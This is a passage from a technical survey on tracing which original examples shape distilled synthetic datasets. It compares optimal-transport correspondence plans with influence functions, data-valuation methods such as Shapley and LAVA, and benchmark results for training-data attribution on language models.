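*Expected Batch Optimal Transport Plans and Consequences for Flow Matching* (Boïté, Delon and Nadjahi, 2026) gives a more precise account for the case where both sides are sampled in batches of size k. It proves that the plan averaged over batches always has the correct marginals, and that with k = 1 this plan pairs every point on one side with every point on the other in proportion to mass. When one side is a continuous distribution, the averaged plan approaches the true optimal plan as k grows. If that side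 is a standard Gaussian and the other has finitely many points, the excess transport cost shrinks at least as fast as 1/k. The paper's bound on the squared distance between the two plans shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{k}$. A batch size that gets the cost nearly right could therefore still leave many of the matches wrong.

Boïté and colleagues also compared the averaged plans with an entropically regularised plan and concluded that the two are blurred in different ways. The six-number example is consistent with this. Entropic regularisation with ε = 10 sent almost none of original 12 to 1.5 because the transport cost was so high, while averaging over batches of two sent 20% of it there. A running total from OPTICAL would contain both kinds of blur, though larger batches should reduce the blur from averaging.

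A plan calculated afterwards avoids the batch problem because it can include all 5,000 originals at once and use a single network for the features. But it shows only resemblance. Comparing it with the running total would be a useful check. If the two differed for an image, resemblance to the finished image would be a poor guide to which originals influenced it during distillation.

None of these records includes the photograph each synthetic image started as. That could matter a lot in OPTICAL, because Cui and colleagues report that the method leaves elements unrelated to the class, such as backgrounds, untouched. A synthetic image's background might then come mostly from its starting photograph, even if that photograph has only a small share in the matrix. Saving the starting photograph's identity along with the plan would take almost no extra storage.

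### A surviving plan from Wasserstein barycentres

The barycentre method of Liu and colleagues could leave a better record, because the plan used in its last move specifies exactly how to compute the weighted points to which the method fits the images. The method outputs the points and their weights but not the plan, so anyone who wants this record has to save the plan before the last move. An exact plan of this kind can be mostly zeros, in which case it needs little storage.

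Unlike OPTICAL's matrix, this plan also covers all the originals in a class at once and lets the points have unequal weights. Unequal weights can avoid errors like the misplaced original 3, but Liu and colleagues started with equal ones. They found that ten rounds of adjustment were enough for good accuracy but didn't check whether that was also enough for a good trace.

On ImageNet-1K, the method reached 38.2% accuracy with ten images per class and 60.7% with 100, compared with 63.1% for a classifier trained on the full dataset. These results also rely on labels from a trained classifier.

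The plan explains only part of each image, because the images also have to match statistics calculated over all the originals in their class. Liu and colleagues tested replacing each part, using ImageNet-1K with ten images per class. Replacing the barycentre points with an ordinary classification loss lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 36.4%. Replacing the per-class statistics with statistics for the whole dataset lowered it to 26.8%. The barycentre points therefore seem to matter less for accuracy than the per-class statistics, which lack a good record of how each original contributed.

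### Generating images with a diffusion model

Cui, Qin and colleagues, who developed OPTICAL, later used transport in a different kind of distillation. Their 2025 paper, *Optimizing Distributional Geometry Alignment with Optimal Transport for Generative Dataset Distillation*, makes synthetic images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps.

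At every step, the method draws a new random batch of originals from the class. It calculates the transport distance between this batch and a set containing the unfinished image and all the images already made for the class, then uses the gradient of that distance to update the unfinished image. An image that resembles an earlier one does little to reduce the distance, so the updates tend to make the new image cover originals that the earlier ones missed.

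With ten images per class on ImageNet-1K, a ResNet-18 classifier reached 52.9%, compared with 45.5% for the best competing diffusion method. But that gain also reflects changes to the labels and to how the classifier trains. In a separate test on ImageNette, which used ordinary class labels to isolate the effect of the guidance, adding it raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.7% to 69.1%. The guidance increased image generation time by less than 1%.

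The method calculates a plan at each step, uses it to get the distance, and returns only the distance, so no usable plan remains at the end. Saving the plans wouldn't help much, since each one matches a small random batch to an image that is still partly noise. The diffusion model also supplies most of the image's appearance, which it learned in its own training before distillation began.

The accuracy results are again weak evidence of whether the matches are right. Stronger entropic regularisation gives more diffuse transport plans, but making it ten times stronger in the ImageNette tests changed accuracy by less than a point on all three networks.

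### Selecting generated texts by transport mass

Text is harder to distil by optimisation because words are discrete, so an optimiser can't adjust a word slightly the way it can brighten a pixel. Some methods optimise lists of numbers that stand in for text, but people can't read the results. *TAKE* (Vo, Nguyen and Gupta, 2026) instead generates many readable texts and uses transport to choose among them.

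TAKE first scores each original text. It trains a simple classifier on the originals and saves it at 20 points during training. At each point, it measures how much each text would change the classifier's parameters, and takes the reciprocal. A text's score is the sum of its reciprocals, with early points counting more. Texts that the classifier learns easily get high scores, while mislabelled or confusing ones get low scores. Vo and colleagues derive the score from influence functions, but taking the reciprocal means it no longer estimates a text's influence.

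Next, TAKE fine-tunes a small language model on the originals and uses it to generate 5,000 candidate texts. It converts every text to a vector with a sentence encoder, then calculates a regularised transport plan that moves mass from the originals to the candidates, with each original's mass proportional to its score. TAKE keeps the candidates that receive the most mass.

That last step is flawed. The transport problem, as Vo and colleagues write it, requires every candidate to receive exactly 1/5,000 of the mass, so the plan should give no reason to choose one candidate over another. The unmasked significance score in PreGC has the same flaw, except that there the row totals are fixed.

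Small differences could remain if the Sinkhorn iterations end with a row correction before the column totals have settled, as in the early rounds of the six-number example. If TAKE works this way, its ranking depends on when the algorithm stops, and running it longer would remove the differences. Leaving the candidates' totals free would be simpler, and a candidate close to many high-scoring originals would then receive more mass.

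The experiments suggest that the selection does do something useful. Vo and colleagues reduced AG News, a collection of 120,000 news items in four categories, to 0.1% of its size, or about 120 texts. They compared several ways of choosing the texts, using logistic regression and the language model BERT as classifiers. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Selection method | Logistic regression | BERT |
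|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.4 | 75.9 |
| Nearest to k-means centres | 72.9 | 77.8 |
| Transport with equal weights | 75.8 | 80.9 |
| Transport with scores (TAKE) | 77.1 | 86.5 |

The scores raise BERT's accuracy by more than five points, which would be unlikely if the ranking only broke ties arbitrarily. Either the remaining differences in mass carry information or the software doesn't follow the published description exactly. The BERT figures are also inconsistent with the main results, which give 89.8% for TAKE on the same task. If the random baseline draws from the original texts instead of the generated ones, part of TAKE's advantage could come from the language model rather than the scores. Comparing TAKE with 120 generated texts chosen at random would separate the two effects.

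Compression reduced performance more on other tasks. On IMDb film reviews, BERT scored 71.6% when trained on 25 synthetic reviews and 91.2% when trained on all 25,000 originals. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 51.2% with about 60 sentence pairs and 86.8% with the full set. DiLM, an earlier method that also generates readable text, scored 48.7% on MNLI.

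With equal totals, the 120 texts selected for AG News hold 2.4% of the mass in TAKE's plan. The other 97.6% goes to candidates that TAKE discards, so an original's largest entry will often be for a text that isn't in the synthetic set. The plan therefore isn't a ready-made trace, even though it has a column for each selected text. A new plan between the originals and the 120 selected texts would fix this, preferably with free totals for the selected texts.

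Even then, the plan would be retrospective, because TAKE calculates it only after the language model has learned from the whole corpus and then written the candidates. A large entry for a news item could mean that the model borrowed from it, or just that the candidate is about the same football match.

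## Influence and data value

Correspondence plans describe provenance. Other methods estimate influence directly, usually for a model trained on the original examples rather than on a synthetic set. Comparing their scores with a plan's entries shows what information the plan lacks.

### The leave-one-out effect

To measure the leave-one-out effect of a training example, one removes the example, retrains the model and checks how some behaviour has changed. The behaviour could be accuracy on a test set or the loss on a single photograph. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters learned from the full set and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for those learned without example z, the effect on the loss at a test example t is

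$$L(t,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(t,\hat\theta).$$

The effect is positive if the model does worse on t without z, which means z was helping, and negative if z was doing harm. The same training example can help the model on one test example and hurt it on another.

Measuring the effect of removing each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs would take 50,000 retraining runs. The results would also be noisy, because each run starts from random parameters and uses the examples in a random order, and this randomness can hide the effect of one missing photograph. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines an expected leave-one-out effect, which averages over the randomness. Averaging makes the measurement more meaningful but multiplies the number of runs.

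### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates the effect of removing one training example without retraining the model. It uses a technique from statistics that calculates how the learned parameters change when one example gets slightly more weight.

Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss $R(\theta)$ over n examples. Now give example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes $R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. The parameters move by some amount Δ to a new minimum, where the gradient is zero again:

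$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta)=0 .$$

For a small move, the first term is approximately $\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\Delta$. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move. Since $\hat\theta$ was a minimum, $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero. In the second term, the move changes the gradient only slightly, and multiplying by ε makes that change negligible. This leaves

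$$H\Delta\approx-\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting move by the gradient at the test example gives the estimated leave-one-out effect:

$$L(t,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(t,\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(t,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

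The inverse Hessian converts a pull on the parameters into a movement. While z is in the training set, it pulls the parameters towards values that reduce its own loss, and the other examples pull back. How far the parameters move when z is removed depends on how firmly the other examples hold them in place, which Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other points. The parameters move only a little in a direction that quickly raises the loss on many other examples. The same pull moves them much further in a direction that hardly affects the other examples, so an unusual example can have a large influence.

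Leaving out this resistance gives misleading answers. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and measured how each training image affected its prediction on one test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt. The full formula showed that many of the harmful images were 7s. In another experiment, they trained a network to tell dogs from fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. A plan that matches examples only within each class would not connect those photographs to a synthetic fish.

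The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and that the parameters are at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which meets these conditions, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. For a small neural network that hadn't finished training, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples.

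Larger networks usually violate the assumptions, and their Hessians are too big to invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method from models of at most 300 million parameters to language models of up to 52 billion. It used EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer with much smaller matrices.

Adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, the usual way to make it invertible, creates another problem, which better approximations don't fix. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that such repairs change what the formula estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions approximate the "proximal Bregman response" instead of the leave-one-out effect. This response is roughly how the network would change if z lost its weight while a penalty kept the network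 close to its current parameters and predictions.

### Equal shares, different effects

A regression with four points shows what a plan lacks. Fit a line through the origin, y = wx, to the points (1, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 6). Least squares gives

$$w=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2}=\frac{1+1+4+12}{1+1+4+4}=1.8 .$$

Now compress the data by averaging the points at each x. This produces two synthetic points, (1, 1) and (2, 4), and fitting a line to them also gives w = 1.8. The compression is perfect in this sense, and so is the record, because each synthetic point is exactly half of one original and half of another. The table compares these shares with the effect of each original on w:

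| Original | Share of its synthetic point | Change in w when removed | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| (2, 2) | 1/2 | +0.53 | +0.32 |
| (2, 6) | 1/2 | −0.80 | −0.48 |

All four shares are equal, but removing the point at (2, 6) changes the slope nine times as much as removing a point at (1, 1), and in the opposite direction. The plan doesn't contain the size or sign of these effects.

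Leave-one-out effects cannot be recovered from the plan, because two datasets can have the same plan and the same synthetic set but different effects. If the last two originals had both been (2, 4), the synthetic points, the plan and the fitted slope would be the same as before, but removing either of those originals would change w by −0.13. Telling the two datasets apart requires going back to the originals and checking how badly the model fits each one.

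The influence estimates have the right signs and the right order, but they are too small. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a point is −x(y − wx), and the influence function divides it by the sum of x² over all four points, which is 10. The correct divisor leaves out the removed point's x². For a point at x = 2, it is 10 − 4 = 6, so the estimate is 40% too small. For a point at x = 1, it is 9, so the estimate is 10% too small. In a large dataset, most examples contribute very little to the sum, so this error nearly disappears.

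The effect of removing a group of points is harder to predict. Removing both points at x = 2 changes w by −0.80, but the effects of removing each one separately add up to −0.27, and their influence estimates add up to −0.16. The separate effects add up to less because, when only one point is removed, the other partly compensates for it.

### TracIn, TRAK and datamodels

Influence functions start from the final model. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks at the training run that led to it. When gradient descent takes a step of size η on example z, the loss at a test example t falls by about η times the product of their gradients. TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

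$$\text{TracIn}(z,t)=\sum_k\eta_k\,\nabla L(t,\theta_k)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

This approximates how much the steps taken on z lowered the test loss. It doesn't approximate the effect of retraining without z, because skipping an early step would have changed all the later gradients. In the regression, the four points still pull on w after it settles at 1.8, but their pulls of −0.8, −0.8, −3.2 and +4.8 cancel out. TracIn would keep adding the separate pulls, so its scores would keep growing after the model stopped changing.

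TRAK, from 2023, approximates influence functions more cheaply. A network with a billion parameters has a billion numbers in each gradient. TRAK uses a random projection to turn each gradient into a much shorter list that roughly preserves the products between gradients. It then estimates the curvature from these short lists, as if the network were a linear model with the lists as its inputs. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, write the score that methods of this type use as

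$$g_t^{\top}\big(G^{\top}G+\lambda I\big)^{-1}g_z ,$$

where $g_t$ and $g_z$ are the shortened gradients, the rows of G are the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and λ is a small number that makes the matrix invertible. Longer lists make the estimates more accurate but take more storage.

In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels, a method that doesn't use gradients. They trained many models on random subsets of the data and recorded how each one behaved on a test example. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts this behaviour from the list of examples in the subset. The weight for z approximates the average effect of adding z to a random subset. This can differ from the leave-one-out effect, since a smaller subset may lack the other examples that make z unnecessary.

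### Data value and the duplicate problem

Data valuation usually concerns a model's overall performance instead of a single prediction. *LAVA* (Just, Kang et al., 2023) describes the standard starting point, a utility function U(S) that gives the performance of a model trained on a subset S. The task is to divide the performance of a model trained on the full set fairly among the set's examples.

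Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, does this with a rule from game theory. Imagine adding the training examples one at a time, retraining after each addition and crediting each example with the improvement it brings. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[U\big(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}\big)-U\big(S_{\pi,i}\big)\Big],$$

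where $S_{\pi,i}$ contains the examples that come before i in order π.

Suppose a training set has two identical examples, a and a′, and a third example, b. Whichever duplicate is added first raises performance by 0.6, the other adds nothing, and b always adds 0.3. Example a comes before a′ in half of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is half of 0.6, or 0.3. The same goes for a′, and b also has a value of 0.3. The three values add up to 0.9, the performance of the full set.

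Now suppose someone compresses the three examples into two synthetic ones, a copy of the duplicates and a copy of b:

| Original | Leave-one-out effect (loss of performance) | Shapley value | Share in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.3 | half of the first synthetic example |
| a′ | 0 | 0.3 | half of the first synthetic example |
| b | 0.3 | 0.3 | all of the second synthetic example |

The first two scores differ because they measure different things. Someone who wants to delete one example can delete a without losing performance, as its leave-one-out effect shows. But if a and a′ came from two people who expect payment, paying them according to leave-one-out effects would give them nothing, even though they supplied two thirds of the performance.

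The plan matches neither score. Its shares make b look twice as important as a, but they would be the same whether b raised performance by 0.03 or lowered it by 0.3. Summing the plan's rows doesn't measure importance either, because each original has the same total mass. PreGC's node significance score needs a mask for the same reason.

Unlike the leave-one-out effects, the plan shows that a and a′ belong to the same synthetic example. This might prompt someone to test removing both, which lowers performance by 0.6. But a shared synthetic example is only a clue, because (2, 2) and (2, 6) in the regression also share a synthetic point and have opposite effects.

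Datamodels can produce either kind of result. If each example has a 50% chance of being in a subset, the datamodel weight for a is 0.3, like the Shapley value. If the chance is 90%, a′ is usually in the subset already, so the weight for a drops to 0.06, close to the leave-one-out effect.

Computing exact Shapley values requires knowing how well a model performs when trained on every possible subset of the data. Three examples have only eight subsets, but the number of subsets of 50,000 photographs has more than 15,000 digits. Data Shapley therefore estimates the values by sampling some of the orders in which examples can be added to the training set. Just and colleagues found that sampling methods of this kind still required too much computation to run on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

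### LAVA and the prices behind a transport plan

LAVA, the method of Just and colleagues, values data using optimal transport, without training the final model. It measures the transport cost between the training set and a validation set, a separate set of examples that represents the task. A training example gets a high value if giving it slightly more weight would lower this cost.

The information comes from a second way of writing the transport problem, called the dual. Instead of a table of masses, the dual has a price $f_i$ for each training example and $g_j$ for each validation example:

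$$\max_{f,g}\ \sum_i a_if_i+\sum_j b_jg_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i+g_j\le C_{ij}.$$

Its best total equals the lowest transport cost. The price $f_i$ is the rate at which the transport cost changes as example i gets more mass. Since the total mass has to stay the same, the extra mass must come from the other examples, so Just and colleagues subtract their average price:

$$\text{calibrated gradient of } i \;=\; f_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\ne i}f_k .$$

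The data value is minus this number.

Suppose the training examples are 0, 1 and 10, each with a mass of 1/3, and the validation examples are 0 and 1, each with a mass of 1/2. With squared distances as costs, the results are:

| Training example | Plan: to 0 | Plan: to 1 | Price | Data value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | +41.5 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | +40 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/3 | 82 | −81.5 |

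In the plan, example 10 has an entry as large as example 0's, because all of its mass has to go somewhere. Its value shows that placing this mass adds a lot to the transport cost. The values also predict the effect of removing an example. Deleting example 10 and sharing its mass between the other two should lower the cost by a third of 81.5, or 27.2, and the cost does fall from 27.2 to zero.

On CIFAR-10, Just and colleagues found that the predictions were exact only for changes of about 5% to 25% of an example's mass. For complete removal, they were approximate but still close.

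Solvers produce a transport plan and its dual variables together. *TimeLAVA* (2026), a version of LAVA for time series, includes among its optimality conditions that $f_i+g_j=C_{ij}$ wherever the plan has a positive entry. In the Sinkhorn iterations, an example's dual variable is ε times the logarithm of its row factor $u_i$, plus a constant shared by all examples. Anyone who has computed a correspondence plan this way could therefore keep the dual variables too. But between an original set and a synthetic set, a high value would mean only that the synthetic set represents that original example poorly. LAVA's dual variables give some information about usefulness because the validation set represents the task.

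*TimeLAVA* uses unbalanced transport, so the row totals of its plan carry information about the examples that they don't carry in an ordinary plan. An example's row total is $\frac1n e^{-f_i/\kappa}$, where $f_i$ is the example's dual potential and κ sets how strictly each total is held to $\frac1n$. Examples with higher potentials keep less mass, so the row totals alone would rank the examples by potential.

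*SAVA* (2024) corrects a theorem in the original LAVA paper (Just et al.), which stated that differences between exact values could be recovered from the faster regularised solution. The proof left out a dual variable for the constraint that transport plan entries be nonnegative, and the corrected formula includes it. Rankings based on the regularised (Sinkhorn) solution therefore only approximate the exact ranking.

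Under certain smoothness assumptions, a model's validation loss is at most its training loss plus a multiple of LAVA's transport distance plus an error term. The distance takes account of labels as well as features, which makes LAVA good at finding examples that don't belong. Just and colleagues added strong noise to 12,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and all of them were among the 15,000 images that LAVA valued lowest. When they hid photographs of deer in the truck class, 94% of the first 500 images LAVA flagged were deer. For cats hidden in the dog class, the figure was about 46%.

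A method can do well on these tests by finding bad data that looks unusual, so they don't show that LAVA can rank clean examples by how much a model depends on them. LAVA also gives each example one value for the whole validation set, so it can't explain a single mistake such as a frog labelled as a cat.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

Most recent evaluations of these methods use language models. A common test is the linear datamodeling score, which *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) calculates as follows:

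1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training set.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset and record its output for a test query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

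Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, applied this kind of test to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They used 50 queries and 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the training run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
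| TrackStar | The final model, with shortened gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backwards through every training step to find the exact derivative of the result with respect to each example's weight. SOURCE approximates this by treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each segment of training. Near-perfect prediction is therefore possible, but only for someone who controls the training run and has the resources to save its intermediate states. People who download a finished model can use MAGIC only on their own fine-tuning.

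Li and colleagues measured leave-one-out effects directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,024 text sequences, then retrained it with each of 50 sequences left out in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out the noise, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Their method, LoRIF, reached a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, and LoGRA, an earlier method, reached 0.36. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a method with a correlation of 0.40 puts about 64% of pairs of sequences in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

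Another part of the same study is more relevant to correspondence plans. Li and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score to compare several ways of scoring examples on a larger training set. EK-FAC reached 0.39 and LoRIF 0.34. Multiplying gradients without correcting for curvature reached only 0.06, and RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, reached 0.01. Retrospective plans also rely on similarity between features, although they compare originals with synthetic examples rather than with test queries. These results give little reason to expect similarity alone to reveal influence.

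Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, investigated why methods that follow the training run go wrong. They measured the effect of removing one example from one training step while keeping the rest of the run the same. One cause of error is that most such methods assume plain gradient descent, while most modern models use AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step size using past gradients. Another is the learning rate, which sets how large the steps are. The methods approximate each step's effect as linear, and the resulting errors grow with step size and accumulate over a long run.

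Correcting for AdamW helped in every setting tested, but the results still depended heavily on the learning rate. For the language model Llama 3.2-1B, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. For a small image classifier at a high learning rate, the corrected method reached only 0.09.

In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' *dattri-LLM* (2026), the same corrected method reached a correlation of 0.85 on GPT-2, slightly ahead of MAGIC at 0.83. The test used 512 sequences in batches of 32, so training lasted 16 steps, and each retraining run replayed the original with one sequence removed. Correlations this high show that a method can estimate an example's effect in one short run, but not that it would do equally well for a long run or for the average over many random seeds.

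Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared methods based on gradients, internal states and surface similarity, and found little agreement between their full rankings. They suggest that these methods can still perform similarly in practice because the methods agree on the relative importance of documents. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), matching leave-one-out results doesn't guarantee that a method will be better at finding the right examples, because retraining is noisy.

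### Whether the top-ranked examples are the right ones

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without sentences that had a known property, such as containing words like "anymore" that normally need a negative. On a test of such words, the largest model scored 86% when trained with those sentences and 54% when trained without them, so it had learned from them. For each test query, they then counted how many of the ten sentences ranked highest by influence functions came from the removed group.

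For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the right property. The figure was up to 51% for words like "anymore" and only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a standard keyword search found perfectly. For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, the best result was 35%. Most of the top-ranked sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names.

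A sentence without the property may still be a right answer. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself", and many of the other top-ranked sentences were related in this way. The facts were also hard to isolate. Removing the sentences that linked the two names lowered accuracy by only three or four points, so the model must have learned many answers from elsewhere.

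Removal tests don't depend on people judging relevance by eye. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, researchers trained 270 small language models, each with a different group of sentences removed from its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing the sentences with the highest influence scores lowered accuracy on grammatical tests more than removing the same number at random. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the scores predict the size of the drop. It also warns that when sentences are redundant, removing them may matter only if all of them are removed together.

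Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on 130 million tokens (words or parts of words), mostly biosecurity text, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its performance on biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% raised the loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003.

Other attempts to change a model by deleting its most influential examples have been disappointing. Li, Zhao and colleagues reported poor results in most settings in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and fine-tuning that may not have converged. The more fundamental problem, they said, is that a change in parameters doesn't always produce a matching change in behaviour.

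Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found similar problems in four newer language models. They used influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, looking for examples that affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But keeping the questions and rewriting the answers changed the models much more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The scores were therefore useful for choosing examples to rewrite, even though they didn't reliably predict the effect of deleting them.

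It also matters whether influence is measured for whole documents or individual tokens. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output from a small language model to its training documents. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When they worked with individual tokens instead, discouraging the model from learning roughly 2% of them cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Matlin and colleagues argue that removing data, changing its weight and replacing part of the mixture are separate interventions, and that an estimate made for one shouldn't be used for another.

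### What attribution costs

The more accurate methods tend to be slower. Li and colleagues needed 20 hours to process a batch of 487 queries on GPT-2 with EK-FAC, because it recomputes the gradient of every training example. LoGRA processed the same queries in three and a half minutes but needed 575 gigabytes of stored gradients, for a model with only 124 million parameters. LoRIF could reduce the storage to 17 gigabytes and the time to 26 seconds, but its linear datamodeling score then fell from 0.34 to 0.21.

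At larger scales, preparation takes most of the time. Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Preparing the gradients took 186 to 200 hours, depending on the quality they wanted, and storing them took 334 to 1,335 gigabytes. After that, a batch of 1,000 queries took 4 to 14 minutes. Retraining a model of this size many times wasn't feasible, so they checked the results by training for one extra step on the top-ranked examples and measuring whether the model became more likely to produce the text in the query.

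## Following influence through the synthetic set

An original example can affect a model trained on a synthetic set only by changing the synthetic examples. Attribution can therefore go in two steps, from the model's behaviour to the synthetic examples and then from those to the originals. One shortcut is to measure the leave-one-out effect of each synthetic example and divide it among the originals according to the correspondence plan.

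This shortcut fails on the four-point regression from the previous section. There, the two originals at (1, 1) became one synthetic point at (1, 1), while (2, 2) and (2, 6) became one at (2, 4). The fitted slope was 1.8. Removing the synthetic point (2, 4) lowers the slope by 0.8, so equal shares would give (2, 2) and (2, 6) an effect of −0.4 each. Their true effects are +0.53 and −0.80. The shortcut gets the sign wrong for (2, 2) because removing that original moves the synthetic point up to (2, 6) instead of deleting half of it.

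### The chain rule

The chain rule from calculus takes this movement into account. Suppose original i gets slightly more mass, so that its whole row of the plan is multiplied by 1 + ε. Let $s_j$ be synthetic example j, including its label, and let $c_j$ be its weight in training. If $L_t$ is the trained model's loss on test example t, then

$$\frac{dL_t}{d\varepsilon}=\sum_j\left[\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial s_j}\cdot\frac{ds_j}{d\varepsilon}+\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial c_j}\,\frac{dc_j}{d\varepsilon}\right].$$

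An original example can affect the model in two ways, by moving a synthetic example and by changing that example's weight. In each product, the left factor describes how the model changes with the synthetic set, and the right factor describes how the synthetic set changes with the original example.

The right factors are easy to find for a generating plan, in which each synthetic example is the weighted mean of its column. With the extra mass, that mean becomes

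$$s_j(\varepsilon)=\frac{c_js_j+\varepsilon P_{ij}x_i}{c_j+\varepsilon P_{ij}} .$$

Differentiating at ε = 0 gives

$$\frac{ds_j}{d\varepsilon}=\frac{P_{ij}}{c_j}\,(x_i-s_j),\qquad \frac{dc_j}{d\varepsilon}=P_{ij}.$$

Giving an original more mass moves the synthetic example towards it at a rate equal to the original's column share times the distance between them. In the six-number example, 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have a share of one quarter in synthetic example 1.5. Giving more mass to 3 moves the synthetic example up at a rate of 0.375, while giving more to 1 moves it down at a rate of 0.125. Giving more mass to an original at 1.5 wouldn't move the synthetic example, however large the original's entry in the plan, but it could still affect the model by making the synthetic example count for more.

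These rates describe small changes in mass. Removing an original with column share $q$ moves the mean by $-\frac{q}{1-q}(x_i-s_j)$. This change is twice the estimate from the rate when the share is one half, but only 0.1% larger than the estimate when the share is 1/1,000.

For the left factors, the reasoning behind influence functions applies again, this time to the synthetic set. Suppose the trained parameters θ minimize the weighted loss $\sum_jc_jL(s_j,\theta)$, whose Hessian is $H_S$. Let $B_j$ describe how the gradient for $s_j$ changes as $s_j$ moves. Putting the two steps together gives

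$$\frac{dL_t}{d\varepsilon}=-\sum_jP_{ij}\,\nabla L(t,\theta)^{\top}H_S^{-1}\Big[\nabla L(s_j,\theta)+B_j(x_i-s_j)\Big].$$

The expression in square brackets is a linear approximation to $\nabla L(x_i,\theta)$, the gradient for the original example. Two-step attribution is therefore an ordinary influence function, except that the Hessian comes from the synthetic set and the original's gradient is estimated from the synthetic example's. The plan's entry only sets the scale, and the difference $x_i-s_j$ distinguishes originals with equal shares.

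This could greatly reduce the computation needed for attribution. For a given test image, the slow products need to be calculated only once per synthetic example. Scoring an original CIFAR-10 image then takes little more than multiplying two lists of 3,072 numbers, instead of calculating a new gradient over all the network's parameters.

### The regression in two steps

In the four-point regression, we can follow each removal exactly by recomputing the means and weights, then fitting the line again. After removing (2, 6), for instance, the second synthetic point is at (2, 2) with a weight of 1, and the first is still at (1, 1) with a weight of 2. The new slope is

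$$w=\frac{2\cdot1\cdot1+1\cdot2\cdot2}{2\cdot1^2+1\cdot2^2}=1 .$$

The table gives the slope after each removal, including what happens if only one of the two routes is followed:

| Original removed | Mean only | Weight only | Both | Retraining on the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A point at (1, 1) | 1.80 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| (2, 2) | 2.60 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| (2, 6) | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

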